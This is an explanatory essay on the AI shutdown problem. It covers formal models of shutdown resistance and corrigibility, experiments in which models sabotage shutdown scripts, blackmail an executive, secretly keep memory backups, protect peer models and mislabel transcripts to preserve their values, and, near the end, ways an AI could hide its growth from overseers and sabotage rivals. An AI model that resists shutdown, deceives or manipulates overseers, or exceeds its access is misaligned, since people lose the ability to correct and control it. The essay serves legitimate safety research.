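Whether an agent should resist shutdown depends on what it would lose and what resistance would cost. Let L be the value that shutdown would destroy, and p the chance of shutdown if the agent leaves its off switch alone. Disabling the switch takes effort worth c and carries a chance r that people notice and shut the agent down anyway. The agent should disable the switch only if

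pL > c + rL.

Suppose a robot is fetching coffee worth 10 units and has a 5% chance of being shut down on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, it loses 0.5 units on average. Disabling the switch takes effort worth 0.1 units, and the robot loses the value of the coffee if people notice. If the chance of that is 1%, disabling the switch loses only 0.2 units on average, so the robot should do it. If the chance is 10%, the average loss is 1.1 units, and the robot should leave the switch alone.

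A more valuable goal doesn't always favour resistance. Raising L raises both sides, so if detection is more likely than shutdown would have been without resistance, resisting isn't worthwhile however valuable the coffee is. People who detect resistance may also do something worse than an ordinary shutdown, such as scrapping a robot they had only meant to pause for an hour. An AI that became better at hiding its actions would have a smaller r, and might start to resist even if its goals stayed the same.

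Some goals need no further guidance once an agent has set them in motion. Many fish release their eggs and swim away, and an AI that only wants to send a probe out of the solar system may have nothing to do after the launch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) accepts this exception for goals that an agent can delegate or achieve by starting an irreversible process. But the agent must be confident that the process will work and that nobody will undo it. If the AI could stay and repair the probe's software, L is small but not zero.

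A near deadline also limits what an agent can lose. Clark excludes goals that take almost no time and agents that don't plan far enough ahead to care about an interruption. But a deadline can make a brief pause more harmful. If the café closes in five minutes, switching the robot off for ten minutes ruins the errand, whereas a robot with all day would lose very little.

An agent might also be indifferent to shutdown. Gallow doubts that an agent with random desires would favour survival, but Clark replies that his argument doesn't rely on random desires. He argues that if a goal takes time and needs the agent, an early shutdown makes success less likely. An agent could still be indifferent if it valued shutdown exactly as much as finishing its work. Designers would have to build this indifference in deliberately, as many have tried to do.

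### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that it treats a human's decision to switch it off as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. The robot can immediately take an action it is considering, switch itself off, or tell the human and wait for them to allow the action or switch the robot off.

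Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that only the human knows which.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. A robot with this uncertainty therefore keeps its off switch working.

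The advantage disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10. The advantage also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which falls to 2 when e is 0.4. The table repeats this calculation for more confident robots.

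| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In each row, the error rate in the last column equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, so the robot defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself. If its confidence is justified, overriding a less reliable human serves her better on average. But suppose the robot is 95% confident when its true chance of being right is 60%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot acts immediately, which is worth 2, when deferring would have been worth 5.

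Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a milder assumption about human error, that people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. They still find cases where a robot shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. A robot also has no reason to preserve an off switch that is as random as a lightning strike.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot would defer so readily that it would be too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with a human who makes mistakes leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then not always.

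Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an uncertain AI might not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it is not sure of learning our actual preferences. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. They also point out that if the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

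An AI may also know things that the human does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI helping a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that suits the system has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Code for the new system crashes the old one, for a payoff of −5, while code for the old system fails safely on the new one, for a payoff of −1.

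If the AI always asks permission, the human does best to approve only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore has the AI bypass her some of the time, even though both want the same result and she is perfectly rational. If either could tell the other everything it knew, the better-informed one could make the decision. Giving the human a smaller amount of extra information can backfire, though, by making the AI defer less.

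*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it can still learn a lot from the programmers. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain that its goal is to maximise satisfaction. In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is already to do what the human really wants, so the result doesn't help if designers specify that goal wrongly.

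### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, modification and shutdown by one's legitimate operators. Soares and colleagues also want a corrigible AI to avoid deceiving its programmers, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. They study a simplified version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button and must meet five requirements:

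1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or try to get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues argue against penalizing an agent for tampering with its shutdown button, because an agent with a reason to resist would search for methods that the penalties didn't cover. If a toaster burned bread, they point out, nobody would fix it by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want an agent that has no reason to resist.

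A simple design gives the agent its normal score if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its normal work is worth 100 and there is a 10% chance that someone presses the button. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent expects to score 90 and would give up almost 10 units to prevent anyone from pressing it. If shutting down is worth 200, the agent would prefer that someone press it, and might do harm to persuade people to do so. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives.

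Researchers call this approach utility indifference. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) introduces it with the example of a guard who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the guard, so Armstrong wanted to remove its reason to do so. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the AI should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself.

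Indifference doesn't achieve this last aim. As Clark reports, Soares and colleagues proved that their indifferent agent would not accept even the smallest loss to make its successors obey the button. If leaving the button out of a new system saved a second of work, the agent would leave it out.

They also found that such an agent can have a reason to "manage the news". Suppose a project has an equal chance of being worth 100 or 0, so the agent expects 50. The designers set the reward for shutdown equal to the average value of the agent's work when nobody presses the shutdown button. The agent then arranges for someone to press the button whenever the project is going badly. The remaining cases are all worth 100, so the shutdown reward also rises to 100, and the agent's expected score doubles even though its work is no better.

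*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the results of Soares and colleagues follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on any special feature of shutdown buttons. If an agent prefers one of two situations and can influence which one occurs, it will try to bring about the one it prefers.

### Thornley's theorems and the ways around them

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley made this difficulty precise by considering an agent that can prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to press it itself. The agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

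*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out six assumptions behind this result. Most are standard conditions on rational choice. For example, the agent must prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C, and it must plan by predicting its own later choices. The most disputable assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

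Thornley also proves that more patient agents will give up more to control the button. Suppose an agent earns one unit a day and values each day 10% less than the day before. Its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units, so it would give up at most 10 units to avoid certain shutdown. If it values each day only 1% less than the day before, it would give up as many as 100.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from these results. He gives the example of his dog, who would like to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent may similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also be reluctant to disobey them. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an AI that always does what we want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't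 always obey either but will not eat him, and that Thornley's argument is far from showing that an AI would ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe.

This is a good reply for an AI that has learned to care about people. But it gives no protection if training fails to produce that concern, which is when people would most need the shutdown button to work. The proposals that follow try to make an agent accept shutdown even if its other values are wrong, and each changes an assumption of the theorem.

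Thornley's proposal, called POST, is to train agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a productive hour to a wasted hour, but would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. This isn't the same as valuing them equally. If you value two jobs equally, a small bonus for one makes you prefer it, but if you can't rank them, it may not. An agent that has no preference about how long it runs therefore shouldn't give up anything to change it.

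Thorstad describes a test in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in a small grid containing a button that extended the game. The researchers rewarded agents for choosing each possible game length equally often and for collecting as many coins as they could in the time available. The agents came close to the best possible result on both measures.

Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. In his example, the game lasts two steps, and pressing the button adds three more. Suppose an agent can reach one coin in two steps or two coins in five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins, whereas a POST agent presses it only half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the POST agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this drawback.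 People might accept it for an AI that could otherwise evade their control, but it would be hard to justify if asking an AI to stop worked just as well.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose instead making shutdown the AI's final goal. If the AI worked out how to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off rather than to harm people. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but don't think this problem is very serious. They also note Clark's point that such an AI might still protect itself against permanent damage during a temporary shutdown.

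*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) lists what a safety proof for this kind of system would require. The AI starts inside an inner barrier with its shutdown button on the other side, and a stronger outer barrier keeps it away from the world. It must become able to break the inner barrier before it becomes dangerous, and its abilities must not jump past that stage. It must then press the button immediately. Even if all this works, people might ignore the warning and continue the project.

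Other proposals keep the AI's ordinary task and change how it values correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for altering any goal to meet every requirement on Soares and colleagues' list except the one about new agents, which an extension covers. The AI doesn't already have to want what people want, but its original goal must still lead it to keep people informed enough to know when to press the button.

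*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of values and proves that they meet all five requirements, even if the agent can't observe everything and makes copies of itself. It also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, or beneficial without being corrigible. The paper's design ensures both if people are reasonably vigilant.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences. "Non-Archimedean" means that one value can outrank another so that no amount of the lesser value makes up for any loss of the greater. This would solve the problem that a large enough gain can always outweigh a finite penalty. But an agent that ranked obedience above everything else in this way might spend all its time checking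 that the shutdown button worked, because even a tiny increase in the chance of obeying would matter more than its task.

Each of these proofs applies to a trained model only if training has given the model the preferences specified in the proof, and researchers can't yet identify a large model's goals reliably enough to check.

### Human override as a cost

Clark's *The Veto Variable* considers an AI that has none of these safeguards and sees no value in human corrections, but that people can stop or change at any time. Clark argues that if the AI's goal takes time and doesn't depend on human welfare, the AI can expect to achieve less of it the more likely people are to intervene. This holds whether the goal is to make paperclips or to prove theorems.

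The claim says that the AI would benefit from less interference, but not that it should do anything about it. Clark gives the net gain from an attempt to weaken human control as

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d).

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is the expected loss it would then prevent, and c is the value the AI gives up to make the attempt. The attempt has a chance p of provoking an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That intervention would cause a loss of d′, whereas the AI expects a loss of d if it complies.

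Suppose the goal is worth 100 and there is a 5% chance that people stop the AI completely, so d is 5. The AI could try to persuade its overseers to relax, which uses up 0.5 units and has an even chance of recovering 4. If the attempt has a 2% chance of provoking a complete shutdown, it is worth 2 − 0.5 − 1.9 = −0.4, and the AI should comply. If that chance is only 0.5%, the attempt is worth about 1. Good monitoring can therefore make compliance the better choice by raising the chance that an attempt provokes a shutdown. Good behaviour can do the same by making people less likely to stop the AI. If that chance were only 0.5% to begin with, the AI couldn't recover more than the attempt uses up.

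If the AI got rid of people altogether, it would also lose the labour and electricity they provide. If that loss reduced the goal's value by 60 units, the AI would end up 55 units worse off even if it were certain to succeed without effort. But this dependence doesn't protect the few people who control the off switch, since an AI could lock them out without losing the rest of the workforce.

Clark claims that if interruptions can only do harm, fewer are better. He calls this nearly analytic, meaning that it almost follows from its own terms, and it holds up mainly because it is so limited. It doesn't cover goals that run by themselves, tasks that take almost no time, agents like Thornley's that lack the relevant preferences, or an AI that expects people to catch its mistakes. If interventions set an AI back 5 units on average but prevent mistakes that would have set it back 7, it should want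 to keep its overseers. Describing override as a setback for any goal therefore omits important exceptions. Many other things, such as hardware failure, also reduce an AI's chances of achieving its goal, and Clark accepts that the effect of human control may be negligible.

Clark's more original argument concerns an AI that does aim at human welfare. Such an AI might manipulate the few people who can overrule it, though it wouldn't exterminate the people it wants to help. Clark guesses that about 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion oversee advanced AI. If the AI adds up everyone's welfare, manipulating all the overseers reduces the total by at most 2.5 millionths, even if it ruins their lives. Weakening their control might let the AI achieve an extra thousandth of its goal. If the whole goal is worth as much as humanity's total welfare, that gain is 400 times the loss.

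The figures depend on how the AI measures welfare. If people are worse off whenever they lose control over how they are governed, the manipulation harms billions rather than thousands. An AI that treated its overseers' autonomy as a strict limit wouldn't make the calculation. If the overseers' corrections were worth a thousandth of the goal, the AI would gain nothing by silencing them.

Clark also tested whether AI models would reach his basic conclusion on their own. He gave eight models from different developers an abstract description of an agent that has a fixed goal, can be overridden by its overseers, and considers their corrections worthless. Six of the eight usually concluded that override lowers the agent's expected success whatever its goal, and that the agent has a reason to make override less likely or less harmful. Clark had rewritten the description after an earlier trial, in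 which three models didn't draw the second conclusion because the description put override outside the agent's control. The result shows that current models can follow the argument when given its premises, but not that any of them has a fixed goal or considers human correction worthless.

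## What experiments with current AI systems show

Clark asked models what an imaginary agent would have reason to do. Other researchers have put models in the agent's position, usually by giving a language model a simulated job and software tools, and telling it that someone is about to switch it off.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

The simplest test comes from Palisade Research, an independent laboratory. A model solves a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it receives a warning that running the command again will shut it down. Palisade counts the model as resisting if it still answers later problems.

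Palisade first ran the shutdown test in May 2025. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested 13 models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interrupted its work, but in only 2% when told to put shutdown above any other instruction.

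Thorstad correctly points out that the models did no significant harm, that this is one study of one task, and that a single model accounted for most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions. But the high rates of resistance without the extra line still matter, because few people who give an agent a task will think to add it.

BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an independent replication, found a similar effect. It ran 100 trials of one condition and estimated a resistance rate between 8% and 22%, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had found in 1,000 trials with the same model.

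In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steers a robot dog around a room that contains a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show whether the real and simulated rates differ, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but didn't end it. In Palisade's example of resistance, the model changed the dog's software rather than trying to keep the person away from the button.

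### Were the instructions clear?

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what the user wanted. The user had asked them to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, without saying which mattered more. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version of the test 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately ran the command that would trigger the shutdown, so pausing to save its work counted as a failure.

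| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

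OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

If Gemini valued survival for its own sake, it should have resisted more when told it would be wiped and replaced, but it did not. The last row fits the confusion explanation, but it also fits an agent like Russell's coffee robot, which has no reason to resist once its task is over.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the confusion explanation more directly. Among the runs where Gemini had no advance notice and failed to comply, a third included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Failures were rarer with advance notice, but 89% of them included such reasoning. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers compares the model to an escape room player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game, and assumes that the real challenge is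 to get the key anyway.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim to have found a general solution. Even in their version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the ones the two researchers wrote. No failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

In the same discussion, the researcher and a critic disagree about what it would mean if the models resisted only to finish their task. The researcher calls this "narrow" instrumental convergence and considers it manageable, because if a model gets its goal from the prompt, people can add a rule there that outranks the goal. The critic replies that this is exactly the reasoning the theory predicts, and that a model that works it out afresh for every task is about as dangerous as one with a lasting wish to survive. Their main disagreement is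 whether one general rule would be enough. The researcher expects more capable models to understand such rules better, while the critic expects that people would have to forbid each harmful subgoal separately and would miss some.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, published in June 2025, researchers gave each of 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

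DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that a conflict between a model's goal and the company's could trigger harmful behaviour, and so could a threat of replacement alone. With neither present, the models behaved ethically. Telling a model not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

The most puzzling results come from tests in which the models were threatened only with replacement. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, Anthropic says that it gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the new system had the same priorities. An agent that cared only about results would have had little to lose, because its successor would carry on the work. Most models blackmailed the executive anyway. Some doubted that the successor's priorities were the same, which is a reasonable instrumental motive. Others declared self-preservation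 critical or made up an ethical rule that permitted it. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a Google DeepMind team traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. The risk fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use. This explanation is hard to reconcile with blackmail by models that had no explicit goal, unless something else in Anthropic's scenario had a similar effect.

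Older tests also found that the wording of a goal affected a model's behavior. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that another model would soon replace it. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2% of runs. In a related test, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs with the strong wording and less than 1% without it.

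### What training changed

Anthropic has since trained Claude not to do this. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the company's test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that helped produce this result.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations like those in the test, but this reduced its average misalignment rate over three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. A set of conversations 28 times smaller did equally well, even though the AI in them faced no dilemma and only advised users who did. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and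 stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A model that scores zero on the blackmail test may still misbehave in other situations. After Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which never saw those scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 also seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being under evaluation.

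Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 2026 models. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent has to run a training procedure that it objects to because the procedure would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those runs. The other 11 models produced only one hidden intervention in 220 runs, but nine of them interfered openly in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs.

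In another scenario, closer to Palisade's question, the instructions told Gemini to accept a shutdown gracefully. When the operator ordered one, Gemini first backed up its memory. The operator then told it to remove the backup, but it secretly kept a copy. This is a single transcript from a search for bad behaviour, so it shows that the model can act this way but not how often it does.

### Protecting values

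One experiment by Lynch and colleagues tests goal protection rather than survival, and has better controls than most. A model reads transcripts in which Claude refuses an operator's order on ethical grounds. It must label whether Claude followed the order, and the correct label is always no. The researchers vary only what they tell the model about how its label will be used.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases when the researchers said that an honest label would help train such refusals out of future models, and in 17% when they said that a false label would. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%. Models from other companies gave wrong labels in only 1% to 14% of cases in the first condition, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had picked transcripts about values that matter to Claude models. When Claude models had a formal option to decline,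 they mostly took it, but several still gave false labels in 4% to 27% of cases.

This is fairly good evidence that current models will sometimes act to preserve values they approve of instead of following an instruction. The behavior resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, except that the models weren't always trying to preserve their own values. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning was about future versions of itself, but in other cases the models objected to any AI losing the habit of refusing harmful requests.

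### Models that protect other models

In the best-known 2026 experiments on how models treat one another, the models protected each other, whereas the theory predicts that an AI would suppress rivals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models and found the protective behaviour in all of them.

In these scenarios, a model works for a fictional company and has to grade a second model or manage the server that holds the second model's files. If it does the job properly, the second model will be shut down or deleted. Nobody asks the first model to prevent this. The only information it has about the second model is how the two interacted in earlier exercises, which earned them a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

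In the results Kahn reports, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's files to safety in up to 97%. Other models inflated the peer's marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. All the models gave some protection even to peers with a bad record. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when it knew of a peer, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it did not.

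The researchers don't know why this happens. Fortune (2026) quotes them suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or even "something resembling AI solidarity". A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, makes the solidarity explanation less likely. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and the four models it tested protected the human about as much as the AI. The models may have learned from human text that people hesitate to end a colleague's career, and applied this to software.

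The replication confirmed the general pattern in five models, but the rates are unstable. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they reran that model. In one family of models, larger versions generally protected peers less than smaller ones did.

These findings neither support nor refute the prediction that AIs suppress rivals, because the second model is hardly a rival. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, explains that both agents normally belong to the same model family. Their shared history consists of trust games, which the researchers chose because the games had nothing to do with the task. Even a peer with a trust score of 2.1 is only unhelpful and doesn't compete for anything the first model needs. The theory also predicts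 that an AI would treat a copy with the same aims as an ally.

The replacement tests come closer to rivalry. In one, the replacement was o1's competitor, but o1 interfered with it in only about 2% of runs. In Anthropic's scenario, the models threatened the executive rather than the successor. A proper test would give two AIs incompatible goals and a limited supply of something both need, then vary how much the loser would lose. If sabotage became more common as the conflict grew, that would support the prediction. If models still protected an AI that was about to take everything they needed, habits learned from human text would be stronger than the incentive to sabotage it.

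### Extra resources and control of machines

In the experiments so far, a model starts with everything its task requires and then faces losing something. These experiments don't measure whether a model gathers more computing power, money or access than it needs. Some cases come close to testing this. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini worked as a security agent and defended access it already had, making unauthorised changes and deleting files after learning that such changes could lead to it losing some of its permissions.

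*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a real incident in which agents that OpenAI was running internally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also set up an unsanctioned message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. They clearly went beyond the access that people had given them. But the incident had no control group, so we can't tell whether they would have done the same if the extra access had been useless for their work.

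*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in current systems. The paper attributes this to the systems' limited sophistication rather than to a mistake in the theory. That may be right, but the same explanation could excuse any negative result unless researchers specify in advance how capable a system must be before the theory predicts that it will seek power.

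There is no good evidence either way on whether current AI systems seek physical manipulators. Palisade's model already had control of the robot dog, so that experiment did not test this. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude completed more tasks and took about half as long. This measures how much Claude helps people who want to control a robot, not whether Claude would try to get one. A direct test could offer an agent a robot or a hired helper at a small cost, for some tasks that need physical work and some that don't. If the agent kept acquiring helpers it had no present use for, it would be behaving as the theory predicts.

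### Four explanations of the results

Each of the four main explanations predicts a different result when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Explanation | Result that would set it apart |
| --- | --- |
| Instrumental reasoning | Resistance rises and falls with what shutdown would cost the model's goal, and stops if a trusted successor will finish the work |
| Imitation of stories about AI | Resistance changes with the plot, the characters' names or the fiction in the training text, while the stakes stay the same |
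| Ambiguous prompts | Resistance disappears once the instructions say which order comes first, however much the model would lose |
| Training that rewards finishing tasks | Resistance grows during such training, along with a habit of getting round other obstacles, such as a locked file |

Some of the evidence for instrumental reasoning comes from what models write. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model told to serve American interests reasons that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", and turns to blackmail. Written reasoning may not reflect what causes the behaviour, so the controlled comparisons are stronger evidence. The labelling experiment fits this explanation well, since the false labels largely disappeared when they no longer served the model's values. The explanation doesn't fit well with cases where a model used blackmail to stop a successor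 with the same goals, except where the model doubted that the goals were the same.

Kutasov and colleagues favour a version of the imitation account. They think Claude 4's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, hadn't taught it how to act as an agent, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. In support, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The stakes were the same, so instrumental reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. The success of training on stories about good AIs is weaker evidence, because those stories may also have taught the model better values, which could reduce misbehaviour whatever its original cause.

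Ambiguity explains much of what happened in Palisade's original test, but not every result in these experiments. Some models blackmailed people despite a clear instruction not to. The operator's wishes were also fairly clear when Gemini secretly kept a copy of its memory.

Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that models learn to work around obstacles because training in maths and coding rewards them mainly for correct final answers. Kutasov and colleagues argue against a related idea, that Claude's blackmail came from its other training, because further reinforcement learning made their models behave better. But the runs they describe used only training environments aimed at reducing harm. To test Palisade's suggestion, researchers would have to save copies of a model throughout its training on maths and coding and give each copy the shutdown test.

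These explanations can also work together. If the prompt is unclear, the model has to choose between finishing and stopping, and a model that was rewarded in training for finishing will tend to choose finishing. It may then reason, correctly, that it can't finish if somebody switches it off.

### From these models to a superintelligence

The experiments establish that a system can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct or being designed to resist. Before 2024, the case for this rested mostly on thought experiments about chess-playing robots. The experiments also show that models can connect being shut down with failing at a task and act on that connection, at least when the scenario pushes them towards it.

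The percentages don't apply to a superintelligence, or even to ordinary use of the same models. Researchers often adjusted their scenarios until a model misbehaved. Lynch and colleagues warn that their rates partly depend on which models they used while developing each scenario, and Apollo Research described its tests of o1 as measuring what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do.

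Good behaviour in current models is also hard to extrapolate to more capable systems. Current models are often too clumsy to misbehave without being caught, and they may comply for that reason. Many also produce outputs suggesting that they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 12 of its 20 runs in the training scenario, though it hid its interference about as often in those runs as in the others.

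Greater ability should affect the four causes differently. A superintelligence would rarely misunderstand which of two orders a user cares about more, so resistance from confusion should fade as models improve. Resistance from instrumental reasoning should become more selective, appearing mainly where it would succeed and where the goal depends on it. A falling rate of resistance in tests like Palisade's could therefore mean either that models are safer or that they are better at choosing when to resist. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the chance of detection separately, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

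## Waiting, trading or acting: how the three subgoals conflict

An AI deciding when to resist would also have to consider rivals and physical manipulators, because pursuing one aim often sets back another. Robot factories are hard to hide, and people who become suspicious can switch the AI off. Staying hidden protects the AI but gives rival projects time to finish. Attacking people might remove both the threat of shutdown and most of the rivals, but it would also remove workers the AI may need for decades, if Lee's forecast is right.

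Arbital lists ways for a young AI to grow without provoking opposition. It could hide its growth, for instance by falsifying the figures its programmers watch to suggest slow progress. It could also let them see the growth and persuade them to welcome it, perhaps by defending them against some other threat. Persuasion eases the conflict between gathering manipulators and staying safe, because the AI wouldn't need to hide factories that people wanted to build.

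*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that largely escapes the conflict. Officially it only advises a company on strategy, but its advice has always been right and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The company grows powerful by following the advice, while code that the AI wrote quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. The AI has plenty of manipulators, and its owners have every reason to keep it running. But this works only while the AI's plans look like good business. If it wanted something the company would never agree to, it would eventually have to give that up or turn against people.

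### When an attack is worth the risk

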